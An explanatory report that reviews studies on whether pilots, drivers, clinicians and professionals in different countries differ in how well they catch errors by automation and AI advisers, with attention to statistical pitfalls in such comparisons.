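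Helmreich and colleagues suggest that pilots in some cultures may see the computer as a high-status crew member whom nobody should question, and Chien and colleagues later made a similar prediction about face cultures. But Helmreich and Merritt found in a 1998 book that individualism also predicts attitudes to automation, perhaps because individualistic pilots resent losing their autonomy to a machine. Individualist countries tend to have low power distance, so both explanations predict much the same ranking of countries, but they have different consequences for safety. Brazilian pilots may miss the computer's errors if they defer to it. If the difference arises only because Swiss pilots enjoy flying by hand, the Swiss may reject useful help, and the Brazilians may be no worse at monitoring than anyone else.

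Different habits in answering questionnaires probably can't explain the whole gap. If answers follow a bell curve, a difference of 53 points around the middle corresponds to a shift of about 1.4 standard deviations. That is nearly three times the half-point bias that could produce the gap in the Melbourne survey.

Sherman and colleagues also found that the range of agreement was about four times as wide across nations as across airlines. This suggests that nationality matters more than employer, but the ratio probably exaggerates the difference. A range is the distance between the highest and lowest groups, so it tends to grow with the number of groups. Even if nations and airlines varied equally, 12 nations would on average have nearly twice the range of three airlines and nearly three times the range of two.

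Merritt then used answers from 9,400 pilots in 19 countries to test whether Hofstede's dimensions apply to pilots. The national differences in power distance and individualism reappeared. Uncertainty avoidance reappeared only after the researchers redefined it as a belief that every situation needs a written procedure and that nobody should break the organisation's rules. Pilots in Taiwan, South Korea and the Philippines agreed most with this, and those in Britain, Ireland and the United States were among those who agreed least. Pilots also had higher power distance scores than Hofstede's IBM employees, and their scores varied less between countries. Their profession therefore seems to narrow national differences in values without removing them.

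### Pilots from different cultures at one airline

National surveys compare pilots who work for different airlines and fly different aircraft, so the differences they find may not come from culture. Chan and Harris (2019), in *Third-Culture Kid Pilots and Multi-Cultural Identity Effects on Pilots' Attitudes*, avoided much of this problem by surveying pilots at a single large airline in Hong Kong. They grouped the pilots by cultural background rather than nationality. Of the 106 who answered, 47 were Western, 21 were Asian and 38 were "third-culture kids", a group that includes people who spent a significant part of their childhood outside their parents' culture, had parents from two cultures or went to an international school.

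| Average answer (1 to 5) | Western | Third-culture | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for automation | 2.82 | 3.13 | 3.29 |
| Reliance on automation | 3.28 | 3.33 | 3.25 |
| "My company expects me to always use automation" | 3.28 | 3.53 | 4.30 |
| Acceptance of autocratic command | 1.79 | 1.85 | 2.11 |

Asian pilots liked automation more than Western pilots did, but the groups reported relying on it equally. Reliance matters more for oversight than preference does. Chan and Harris think training may change reliance more easily than preference, which would fit this result. These results come from the pilots' own accounts of how they fly.

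The difference in preference is also weaker evidence than it looks. As with the repeated sessions in the drone experiment, the analysis counted each answer as a separate observation, so 106 pilots answering four preference questions became about 420 observations. With a correction for this, the difference would remain significant only if the average correlation between a pilot's answers were below about 0.2, which seems too low for questions meant to measure the same attitude.

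The statement about what the company expects doesn't have this problem, because each pilot answered it once. The answers are surprising because all the pilots worked for the same company. Chan and Harris attribute them to a cultural difference in how pilots perceive their employer's wishes. But 94% of the Western pilots had previously flown for another airline, compared with 14% of the Asian pilots. Pilots trained by the airline from the beginning may have absorbed its policy more thoroughly. This statement also had the largest gap of the survey's 59 items, so some of that gap may be due to chance.

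Power distance doesn't explain the result any better. On Hofstede's current questionnaire, the Western pilots scored 63 for power distance and the Asian pilots 26, the reverse of the usual order. Yet the Asian pilots were slightly more accepting of autocratic captains. Chan and Harris suggest that the Asian pilots scored low because many had trained together and saw each other as schoolmates. The group with the lower power distance score liked automation more, which contradicts the pattern in the national surveys.

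Only about 3% of the airline's 3,275 pilots answered, so these groups may not represent their colleagues.

### Is it the nation or the profession?

Hutchins, Holder and Pérez (2002), in *Culture and Flight Deck Operations*, a white paper for Boeing, argue that pilots share a professional culture and that nobody has proved that national culture affects what they do in the cockpit. Hutchins is a cognitive anthropologist who studies aviation, and Pérez is an airline captain trained in anthropology. They object to what they call essentialism, the view that a person's culture is fixed early in life and shows in everything they do, and propose a contextualist view instead. *What Do Cultural Dimensions Reveal about Flight Deck Operations?*, a conference paper on the same debate, traces essentialism to Hofstede.

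Some of the evidence for a shared professional culture is strong. Helmreich and colleagues report that pilots in all 19 countries in one comparison rated "I like my job" at least 4.5 out of 5 on average. Pilots in many countries also believed that emergencies did not impair their decisions and that a true professional leaves personal problems outside the cockpit. One pilot told a training seminar that checklists were "for the lame and weak". Such confidence could weaken oversight in any country, because someone who thinks they are immune to fatigue sees less need for a colleague or a checklist to catch their mistakes.

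Evidence also suggests that pilots partly learn their opinions about automation from other pilots. Hutchins, Holder and Hayward's *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation* surveyed 562 pilots at a large American airline, using questions that the researcher Earl Wiener had asked about a decade earlier. Wiener's pilots had worked for a different airline and had less than half as much experience on automated aircraft, but the two groups gave very similar answers.

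*Rethinking Pilot Attitudes toward Automation*, a draft follow-up, offers an explanation. The researchers interviewed pilots at another American airline who were about to learn to fly the Airbus A320. Those who had flown automated aircraft had the same worries as those who never had, for example that their flying skills would decay. The researchers concluded that interviews and surveys partly record beliefs that circulate in the profession, such as "automation makes you lazy". They then used these beliefs to predict, for 10 of the survey questions, whether opinion would form one cluster or two. Nine predictions were right, but this is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be because the researchers had already seen the survey results.

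All of these pilots worked for American airlines, so their agreement can't show that Korean or Brazilian pilots think the same way, and the national surveys suggest that they don't. But if American pilots repeat what pilots in their country generally think about automation, Korean pilots may do the same when they answer the surveys. A gap of 53 points could then reflect a real difference in professional opinion between countries but reveal little about how pilots monitor an autopilot.

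Monitoring is especially hard to study with a questionnaire. Pilots are supposed to check a display called the flight mode annunciator, which shows what the autopilot is trying to do. Hutchins and colleagues asked whether pilots always consulted it. Several admitted they did not, and wrote in the margin that they knew they should. Others may have said they did because it was the approved answer, even if it was untrue. If pilots in one country feel more pressure to give that answer, the survey would make them look like better monitors.

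### Boeing and Airbus

Pilots' attitudes may also depend on which aircraft they fly. On Airbus aircraft with electronic flight controls, computers normally stop the pilot from exceeding certain limits, such as how steeply the aircraft can bank. On Boeing's 777, a pilot can exceed such limits by using more force on the controls. Airbus gives the software more of the final authority than Boeing does, on the reasoning that a frightened pilot may make a dangerous input.

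The designs also give pilots different cues for monitoring. On a Boeing, the thrust levers move when the automation changes the engine power, and the two pilots' controls move together. On an Airbus, the levers stay still during these changes and the two sidesticks move independently, so pilots have to get more of this information from the displays.

Some of the pilots about to learn the A320 were worried about the computer's authority. One said, "I don't want a computer interpreting what I do." Pilots who could choose their aircraft might pick one that suited their attitudes, but more often the airline chooses. A country whose airlines buy mainly from one manufacturer could therefore appear to have a national attitude to automation that really comes from its aircraft. Chan and Harris point out that the pilots in Helmreich and Merritt's study flew 13 types of aircraft for 36 airlines, and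 that less capable automation may be less popular.

### Training crews to challenge errors

Crew resource management is training in how to share information, divide work and challenge mistakes in the cockpit. Airlines introduced it in the early 1980s after NASA found that pilot error played a part in most crashes. A first officer might practise telling a captain that the approach is unsafe, and a captain might practise inviting such warnings. Pilots also learn to check each other's work. Helmreich and colleagues describe a flight in which a first officer entered the wrong waypoint into the flight computer and the crew found the error in a cross-check before departure.

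The training spread from the United States to other countries with few changes, and Helmreich and colleagues noticed that it was becoming less effective. They attributed this partly to national culture and partly to instructors applying cockpit courses to other occupations, such as cabin crew and refinery workers. They responded by studying which parts to adapt to each culture and by making error management the goal of the training everywhere. Asking a junior pilot to confront the captain may meet resistance, but both want to avoid a crash.

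Some crews have found ways to speak up that fit their own culture. According to Chan and Harris, Helmreich and Merritt found that Filipino pilots overcame high power distance by treating the crew as a family with the captain as its father, so the first officer could speak up out of loyalty without challenging the hierarchy. Some airlines combine dozens of nationalities, which makes a separate course for each culture impractical. *Cockpit Culture Clash* (Pierobon, 2026) reports that one of them, Avion Express, has around 50 nationalities in its cockpits. Its instructors present real-life scenarios and observe whether crew members decide alone or together. One instructor Pierobon interviewed prefers to assess specific behaviour, such as whether a pilot voices a concern, because this doesn't require pilots to adopt any particular culture.

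This approach is sensible, but the evidence for it is mainly instructors' experience. Helmreich and colleagues cite evidence that training can change attitudes, for example to fatigue, but a pilot who has learned the right attitude may still stay silent. They also warn that pilots behave well in tests because they know someone is watching. They expect this to be a bigger problem in countries like the United States, where pilots feel freer to depart from procedures, than in countries where people value rules more. If so, test results would be a more accurate measure of an airline's training in South Korea than in the United States.

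To see ordinary behaviour, the researchers put trained observers on more than 300 flights at three airlines in 1997 and 1998 and promised the crews confidentiality. The observers recorded threats, such as bad weather, and the crews' errors. An error counted as consequential if it led to another error or put the aircraft in an unnecessarily risky position.

| | Airline A | Airline B | Airline C |
|---|---|---|---|
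| Threats per flight | 3.3 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Errors per flight | 0.86 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Share of errors with consequences | 18% | 25% | 7% |
| Consequential errors per flight | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.18 |

The last row multiplies the two above it. Crews at airline C made almost three times as many errors as those at airline A, but about the same number had consequences at both airlines. Airline C's crews may have been good at catching errors, or their flights may have been easier, since they faced far fewer threats. Airlines can therefore differ a great deal in how crews handle errors, and researchers who compare one airline from each of two countries could easily mistake that for a national difference.

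The audits also suggest that a strong belief in rules may prevent few of the errors that have consequences. Deliberate rule-breaking made up 54% of the errors, but only 2% of these violations had consequences. Mistakes in carrying out procedures made up 29%, and 23% of them had consequences. Deliberate violations therefore accounted for roughly 7% of all consequential errors, and procedural mistakes for nearly half. If pilots in Taiwan or South Korea break fewer rules, they would avoid many harmless errors and a few serious ones, but they could still make procedural mistakes. On one flight, a captain pressed the altitude hold button twice, which switched it on and off again, and neither pilot noticed until the aircraft had flown through its assigned altitude.

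### Accidents and national culture

Accidents can show what happens when monitoring fails, but it is easy to overstate culture's role in them. On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 from Seoul hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco, and three passengers died. The aircraft had been too high on its approach. The pilot flying selected an autopilot mode that made the aircraft begin to climb, so he disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. The autothrottle then switched to a mode in which it no longer controlled the speed. The crew noticed too late that the aircraft had become dangerously slow.

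The US National Transportation Safety Board's 2014 report on the crash of Asiana Flight 214 blamed the crew for mismanaging the descent, unintentionally switching off automatic speed control, monitoring the airspeed poorly and abandoning the landing too late. The contributing factors it listed included fatigue, non-standard communication, and complex automation that Boeing's documents and Asiana's training had described inadequately. The board also found that Asiana encouraged full use of automation and did not encourage pilots to fly by hand on ordinary flights. It did not list national culture as part of the probable cause or as a contributing factor.

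Commentators were much quicker to blame culture, and some argued soon after the crash that Korean deference to seniority had kept the crew from speaking up. This doesn't fit the pilots' roles well, because the pilot flying was still learning to fly the 777 and the pilot monitoring him was his instructor. The person who most needed to intervene had the most authority to do so. Deference might still have made the trainee slower to abandon the landing, but it can't explain why the instructor failed to notice the falling speed. The company's automation policy is a more direct explanation for the weak manual flying, and an airline in any country could have adopted it.

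Investigators of another accident did mention culture. An Air India Express Boeing 737 crashed on 22 May 2010, killing 158 of the 166 people on board. The British captain had continued an unstable approach although the Indian first officer tried to get him to abort the landing. Pierobon quotes the investigators, who concluded that an authoritative captain and a first officer who wanted to avoid conflict had created a steep difference in authority, and that "socio-cultural factors also appeared to have played a role".

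Nationality only partly explains this accident. High power distance might account for an Indian first officer's reluctance to insist, but Britain is not known for autocratic captains. The first officer also recognised the danger and said so, though too submissively. The problem was his hesitation to act and the captain's refusal to listen. The accident is therefore useful evidence about how people challenge a superior, but not about how they notice that a machine is wrong.

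Two accidents can't establish whether culture raises the risk in general. Comparing national accident rates would also be difficult, partly because accidents are very rare. Suppose airlines in one country average one crash per million flights and those in another average two. After two million flights each, there would be about a 27% chance that the more dangerous country had recorded no more crashes than the safer one. Researchers could collect more years of data, but aircraft, training and regulation would change in the meantime.

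Countries with high power distance also tend to be poorer, which could affect maintenance, airports and air traffic control. A correlation between culture and crashes would need to remain after adjustment for all of these. Even then, it would not show that crews had supervised automation badly, because many crashes have other causes. Helmreich and colleagues recommend observing normal flights, partly because errors are much more common than accidents. Their observers recorded at least one error on 64% of flights.

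### Drivers and requests to take over

Drivers get far less training than pilots, so national habits might have more influence on how they supervise a car. In a highly automated car, the driver can do something else for a while but must resume control when the system issues a takeover request.

In *Effects of Take-Over Requests and Cultural Background on Automation Trust*, Hergeth, Lorenz and colleagues (2015) tested 80 German and Chinese drivers in a simulator. The Chinese drivers reported more mistrust of the automation than the German drivers did. In both groups, trust was higher after using the system than before, and takeover requests lowered it only temporarily. The drivers' self-reported trust was not related to their behaviour.

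A later simulator experiment also compared Chinese and German drivers in three situations, involving a motorcycle leaving its lane, a pedestrian and a wild animal. The Chinese drivers were significantly slower to take over in two of them, according to a summary in *Take-Over Time* (Strle, Xing and colleagues, 2021). This is the opposite of what we would expect if mistrust made drivers more alert, though the two experiments tested different people.

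Strle and colleagues compared drivers in Seattle and Ljubljana, the capital of Slovenia. A simulated car drove itself along a rural highway behind another vehicle, while the drivers could make phone calls, find music or adjust the air conditioning on a screen. They knew the automation was imperfect and that they were still responsible for monitoring it. Near the end, the vehicle in front braked hard and an alarm sounded.

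| | Seattle | Ljubljana |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 20 | 18 |
| Did not respond | 6 | 0 |
| Average response time of the others | 3.3 seconds | 2.0 seconds |
| Response time if busy with the screen | 3.8 seconds | 2.2 seconds |
| Response time if not busy | 2.7 seconds | 1.8 seconds |
| Crashed | 12 | 11 |

The researchers suggest that the Americans may have trusted the automation more, but they did not measure trust. Although drivers in Ljubljana responded faster, about 60% of drivers crashed in both cities. Among those who responded, the Americans crashed less often (6 of 14, compared with 11 of 18 in Ljubljana), which suggests that the test may not have been equally difficult in both places. The two laboratories used different simulators, and a small difference in how hard the lead vehicle braked or how the brakes worked could have affected both the crashes and the response times.

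Age is another possible explanation. Half of the Seattle drivers were aged 46 to 57, while no Ljubljana driver was older than 39. Strle and colleagues found no significant effect of age, but they could compare the two age groups only within Seattle, with 10 people in each.

More recent studies have collected people's opinions but little data on their behaviour. *Cross-Cultural Expectations From Self-Driving Cars* (Tolbert and Nojoumian, 2025) surveyed 157 people in the United States, Germany and Panama. The Panamanians trusted a car's ability to drive itself less than the other two groups did, and wanted it to drive more cautiously. Hofstede gave Panama one of the highest power distance scores of any country, so the pattern among pilots would suggest more trust there. The paper mentions worse roads and less use of digital technology as possible reasons for the difference.

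With an alarm, drivers also don't have to notice for themselves that something is wrong, which is part of supervising. The Seattle and Ljubljana experiment has a simpler and more direct measure of monitoring, the number of drivers who were using the screen when the vehicle in front braked. This was 13 of 20 in Seattle and 11 of 18 in Ljubljana, nearly two-thirds in each city.

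## Do clinicians in different countries catch a wrong AI recommendation equally often?

No published study appears to have given clinicians in at least two countries the same wrong AI advice and compared how often they noticed it, which is the test needed to answer this question. The takeover experiments tested something different, because drivers heard an alarm when they had to act, whereas a doctor usually gets no warning when an AI system's diagnosis is wrong.

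### A trial in three countries

The closest study to answering this question is *Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making*, a randomised trial with 249 physicians in Indonesia, Kenya and the Netherlands. They worked through the same kind of written cases, some with access to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o and some without. Access raised scores by 18% in Kenya, 10.7% in Indonesia and 7.2% in the Netherlands.

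The trial included no deliberately wrong advice, so it measured how much the model helped. Access to the model narrowed the gap between Kenya and the Netherlands, so Kenyan physicians may have gained the most because they had the most room to improve.

A gain in scores is also weak evidence about over-reliance if the model is usually right. Suppose physicians are right in 80% of cases on their own, the model is right in 90%, and its mistakes are unrelated to theirs. Suppose also that physicians who are wrong adopt a right suggestion half the time. If they switch from a right answer to a wrong suggestion 20% of the time, access to the model raises their accuracy by 7.4 percentage points. If they do so 60% of the time, it still raises their accuracy by 4.2 points. Tripling their over-reliance reduces the gain by about three points, less than the margin of error around the Dutch figure.

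Reader studies, in which many clinicians judge the same images, could provide the missing comparison fairly easily. But researchers tend to group the readers by experience rather than by country. For example, *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* divided its 41 readers, all users of a training website run by the Medical University of Vienna, into three levels of experience. With so few readers, dividing them by country would show little anyway. Other experiments include clinicians from only one country. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) tested physicians based in the United States, most of them academics, and calls for research on whether physicians in other regions respond the same way.

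### Experiments with wrong advice

The pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* used a working AI system that made its own mistakes. Twenty-eight pathology experts, more than half of them with over 15 years' experience, estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images again with the AI's estimate on the screen. The AI did well on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. An answer counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that one type of DNA test needs.

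The experts switched sides to agree with the AI in 67 of the 560 assisted estimates. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38 (7% of all assisted estimates). The switches introduced slightly more errors than they corrected, even though the AI brought the average estimate closer to the truth.

Some of the 38 harmful switches may have had nothing to do with the AI. An expert who estimates 27% for an image could easily estimate 23% for the same image two weeks later, and no group repeated the task without AI help.

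The experts had only 10 seconds for half of the images. They made 19 harmful switches with the countdown and 19 without it. In these cases, their final estimates were off by an average of 28 points with the countdown and 19 without, but with so few cases and so much variation, this difference could easily be chance. The evidence is stronger that experts relied on the AI more under time pressure. A version of the weight of advice averaged 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without.

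More experienced experts relied on the AI less, though that alone doesn't show that they were better at spotting its errors.

The AI's errors were more obvious in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All of them had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a language model's output. In the summer of 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

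| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

Only half of the second group's advice was wrong, so the effect of wrong advice was probably about twice the difference between these averages. If the two groups did equally well on the other three cases, physicians who received wrong advice chose the correct diagnosis about 62% of the time.

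The drop is hard to interpret because the trial had no group without ChatGPT. Some physicians may have abandoned a right answer because of the wrong advice. Others may not have been able to solve the case alone and lacked the help that the first group got. The trial also had no untrained group, so the course may have helped without solving the problem. Everyone had the same time limit, and the averages combine physicians with different amounts of experience.

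The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience mattered a great deal. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
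|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right. A hospital that measured its radiologists' accuracy only in those cases would miss that some of them were more than twice as likely as others to judge a case correctly despite a wrong suggestion.

Other studies found novices more vulnerable to wrong AI advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback on X-ray images lowered accuracy by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 points among students. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which physicians' accuracy held steady when an AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation, while medical students deferred to it more.

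*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, an experiment on ear infections, found that wrong advice misled clinicians less as their experience increased. Those with at least 11 years' experience were also the least likely to keep a wrong answer when the AI was right, so they seem to have been better at recognizing errors, not just more willing to reject the AI's advice.

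### Why these results don't rank countries

Comparing the 7% from the pathology experiment with the figures from Pakistan can't show whether one country's doctors are more careful. The pathology paper gives its participants' age, gender and experience but not their country. More importantly, the 7% is a share of all estimates, including those in which the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start.

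*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) gives a more useful figure, which covers only cases where the physician was initially right and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their right answer in 64.6% of these cases. Two groups that kept their right answers at this same rate could still have very different headline figures.

| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
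| Right without AI | 80% | 60% |
| AI advice that is wrong | 50% | 25% |
| Right answers given up when the AI is wrong | 35% | 35% |
| Harmful switches as a share of all cases | 14% | 5% |

Group X appears almost three times as prone to automation bias only because its members started with more correct answers that they could abandon and received more wrong advice.

Task difficulty affects comparisons of accuracy in a similar way. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI was right and 40% when it was wrong. That drop of 22.5 points is much smaller than the one among the mammogram readers, but the clinicians were also less accurate when the AI was right, so their accuracy had less room to fall.

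The share of wrong advice may also change how people behave. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) gave 35 trauma clinicians 12 recommendations each, three of them wrong. This was meant to provide enough errors to study over-reliance without making participants stop trusting the system. The errors were placed in borderline cases to make them realistic, which presumably made them harder to spot. The Pakistani physicians given flawed advice met an error in every second case, so they had more reason to become suspicious.

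Profession matters too. Most participants in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* were nurses, and the sample as a whole accepted half of the wrong recommendations, despite reporting less trust in them than in the right ones. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI. The dermatologists were classifying skin images, whereas the nurses were judging short primary care cases. If the two samples came from different countries, a reader could easily mistake the difference in reliance for a cultural one.

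The same clinicians can catch wrong advice more or less often depending on how it is presented. In the study of physicians and language models, the physicians resisted 92% of wrong answers without a supporting citation but only 35% of those with one. The researchers did not assign citations at random, so the cited answers may have been more convincing for other reasons. Still, the 57-percentage-point gap is far larger than the eight-point gap between the American and Turkish students' catch rates in the drone experiment.

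How often clinicians reject AI recommendations also changes with time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in one hospital system as it introduced software that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the software flagged at first, but 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the software was reliable, or become less careful. A hospital in its first year with the software could therefore differ greatly from a foreign hospital in its second year for reasons unrelated to culture. Individual radiologists also differed widely, with some rejecting half of the flagged clots and others accepting nearly all of them.

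### Clinics with few specialists

In many countries, the person checking the AI's advice is not a physician. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an OECD average of 3.9. In Kenya, clinical officers with a three-year diploma often provide primary care, frequently without a senior colleague to consult. One might expect them to rely heavily on the AI.

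Agweyu and colleagues tested this kind of support in a randomised trial with 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. The clinics belong to Penda Health, a private network. Its system, AI Consult, used GPT-4o to read the officers' notes during a visit and show a green, yellow or red signal, with red for critical concerns. About 2% of patients had a treatment failure within 14 days whether or not their officer had the system, and the difference was not significant.

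Kenyan family physicians then reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts. They rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers fully followed the advice in 195 cases, partly followed it in 573 and ignored it in 232.

These totals don't show how many of the 42 bad alerts the officers caught, but the false override rate was at least 16%. Even if the officers ignored every neutral or bad alert, they must also have ignored 150 good ones. The reviewers considered 716 of the officers' 1,000 decisions unjustified, and in at least 521 of those, the officers had followed the advice only partly or not at all. Under-reliance was therefore probably the larger problem in these clinics, even though a typical visit lasted only 11 minutes.

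An earlier study at Penda, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), offers some reasons. The research team included staff of Penda and OpenAI. In the first version of the system, clinicians had to click a button to get advice. They used it in only about 60% of visits, and often did not act on correct advice.

Penda then tried giving the advice when the patient was about to leave for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and was uncomfortable taking it back. Too many red alerts were also a problem, because clinicians might start to ignore them. The developers moved the advice to earlier points in the visit and adjusted the threshold for a red alert. In a study of 39,849 visits, clinicians with the redesigned system made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than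 those without it, as judged by physicians who reviewed the records.

Clinicians in any country might refuse to change a plan in front of a patient because they dislike telling the patient that they had just been wrong. The developers could also reduce the problem by changing when the advice appeared, so the refusal doesn't necessarily reflect a culture of saving face, even if an outsider might see it that way.

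### How well health workers in Nigeria filtered advice

A study in Kano, Nigeria, allows estimates of both a catch rate and a false override rate. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), 21 community health workers examined 660 patients at two private clinics. The workers wrote a care plan, received comments from a language model and revised the plan if they wished. A physician then examined and treated each patient independently.

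The model recommended an average of 3.8 changes per patient. About 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest were unclear. The rates below are based on the published averages and assume that changes toward the physician's plan were helpful and changes away from it were unhelpful.

| Recommendations about | Helpful ones followed | Unhelpful ones followed |
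|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |
| All changes, including to the notes | 37% | 34% |

Overall, the health workers rejected about 66% of the unhelpful recommendations, close to the 64.6% of cases in which physicians kept their correct answer in the study of language models. But they also rejected about 63% of the helpful ones, so they caught bad recommendations almost entirely because they rejected most recommendations. They did better with prescriptions and advice to patients than with laboratory tests, where they were barely more likely to follow a good recommendation than a bad one.

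Abaluck and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5, to classify the recommendations. The physician's plan was not always the best one, and the physicians who judged the plans disagreed about their quality. Those who had seen the patients found little improvement in the revised plans. Academic physicians read the records of 59 selected patients, and the share of plans in which they found errors was 16 percentage points lower after revision, apparently because they placed more value on treating high blood pressure. In a comparison between countries, clinicians in one country could seem to miss more errors only because the judges in that country had different standards.

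Nearly 90% of the workers said they trusted the model's advice, yet the workers followed only a third of it. They reported an error in 0.5% of visits, although 56% said at the end of the study that the model sometimes made mistakes. Anyone who reported an error had to write an explanation, and Abaluck and colleagues suspect that this discouraged reports. A manager who judged the model by these reports would have concluded that it almost never made mistakes.

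In some mistakes, the worker neither accepted nor rejected the model's advice. In one case, the model advised a worker to confirm a positive malaria test before starting treatment. The worker removed the test from the plan but kept the malaria drug, and the patient turned out to have malaria.

### Working conditions and attitudes

In the Kano study, the model's recommendations about tests and prescriptions improved when it received the physician's notes on a patient's symptoms instead of the health worker's. The health workers had recorded less of the relevant information, which made the model's advice worse and probably also made it harder for them to recognise the advice as bad. Failing to catch a wrong recommendation can therefore look like poor judgement when the cause is missing information, which more scepticism about AI would not have supplied.

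Clinicians also need the authority to disagree, and neither African study tested this much. Officers at Penda were free to disregard the system. The workers in Kano had instructions to adopt only advice they agreed with, and their plans never affected a patient's treatment. A junior worker in a busy public clinic, whose manager expects staff to follow the software, might reject far less of its advice.

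The law can also discourage physicians from disagreeing with an AI. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) cites American experiments in which lay jurors were more likely to hold physicians liable if they had rejected an AI's recommendation. In some other countries, court-appointed experts decide liability. Two physicians with the same opinion of an AI could therefore have different reasons to accept its advice, depending on who would judge them if the patient were harmed.

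To separate the effects of such conditions from those of attitudes, researchers would have to vary the conditions within each country, as the pathology experiment did with its countdown. They could give a random half of clinicians a senior colleague to phone, or more time per patient, and show everyone the same wrong recommendations. If Kenyan and Dutch clinicians caught the same share of errors under equal conditions, culture would explain little of any difference between them in everyday practice.

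## Do overseers in offices and public services differ by country?

Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre have partly made the country comparison that is missing in medicine. In 2023 they had 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions. About two-thirds received recommendations from an AI system, which discriminated by gender and nationality in half of these cases. Professionals in the two countries reported relying on the AI about equally, and on average they hardly followed it. The countries differed more clearly in whom the professionals chose, because each group favoured its compatriots.

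### Hiring and lending in Italy and Germany

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment in full. First, 528 members of the public in the two countries played the part of applicants. They added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They also received a loan that tripled in value and chose how much of it to pay back. The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well.

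One version of the AI used each applicant's age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality. It gave men a large advantage and Germans a small one. The other version, which the researchers called fair, left out gender and nationality.

The people making the decisions worked in human resources or banking. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair, either to hire to do the sums or to lend money to. About a third decided alone, a third had the fair AI and a third had the discriminatory one. Those with an AI saw an overall grade for each applicant and a grade for each characteristic. The researchers told them which version they had, warned users of the discriminatory one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and said they could disregard it.

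Deciders earned more if the people they chose did well, which gave them a reason to follow the AI, especially the discriminatory version.

| Average result | Correct sums (hiring) | Points repaid on a loan of 100 (banking) |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen without AI | 59 | 109 |
| Chosen with the fair AI | 60 | 107 |
| Chosen with the discriminatory AI | 60 | 110 |
| Recommended by the fair AI | 61 | 115 |
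| Recommended by the discriminatory AI | 65 | 120 |

The AI's lead is probably inflated, because the researchers trained the models on the same 528 people whom the deciders were judging. But the lead was real within the experiment, so an overseer who rejected a recommendation as unfair would often have lost money. The payments rewarded people for catching recommendations that picked the weaker applicant, but not for catching discriminatory ones.

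### How far the deciders followed the AI

Gaudeul and colleagues measured reliance by comparing the difference between two applicants' overall grades with the decider's choice. Even when one applicant was two grades ahead, the largest gap in the study, deciders chose that person only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some of the extra five points would have appeared without any AI, because the deciders and the AI both tended to prefer people with higher incomes and better interviews. After adjusting for such characteristics, the researchers still found that a better grade made an applicant more likely to be chosen.

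Deciders were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, but they barely followed either, which left little room for a difference to appear. The result is therefore weak evidence that they failed to notice discrimination. The researchers have stressed different sides of it. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024), an early summary by the Commission team behind the study, says that overseers largely ignored the AI's advice. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) emphasises that they were just as likely to follow either version. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a shorter paper on the experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, concludes that the deciders showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. That seems the best description,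 since most of them would have earned more by always agreeing with the AI.

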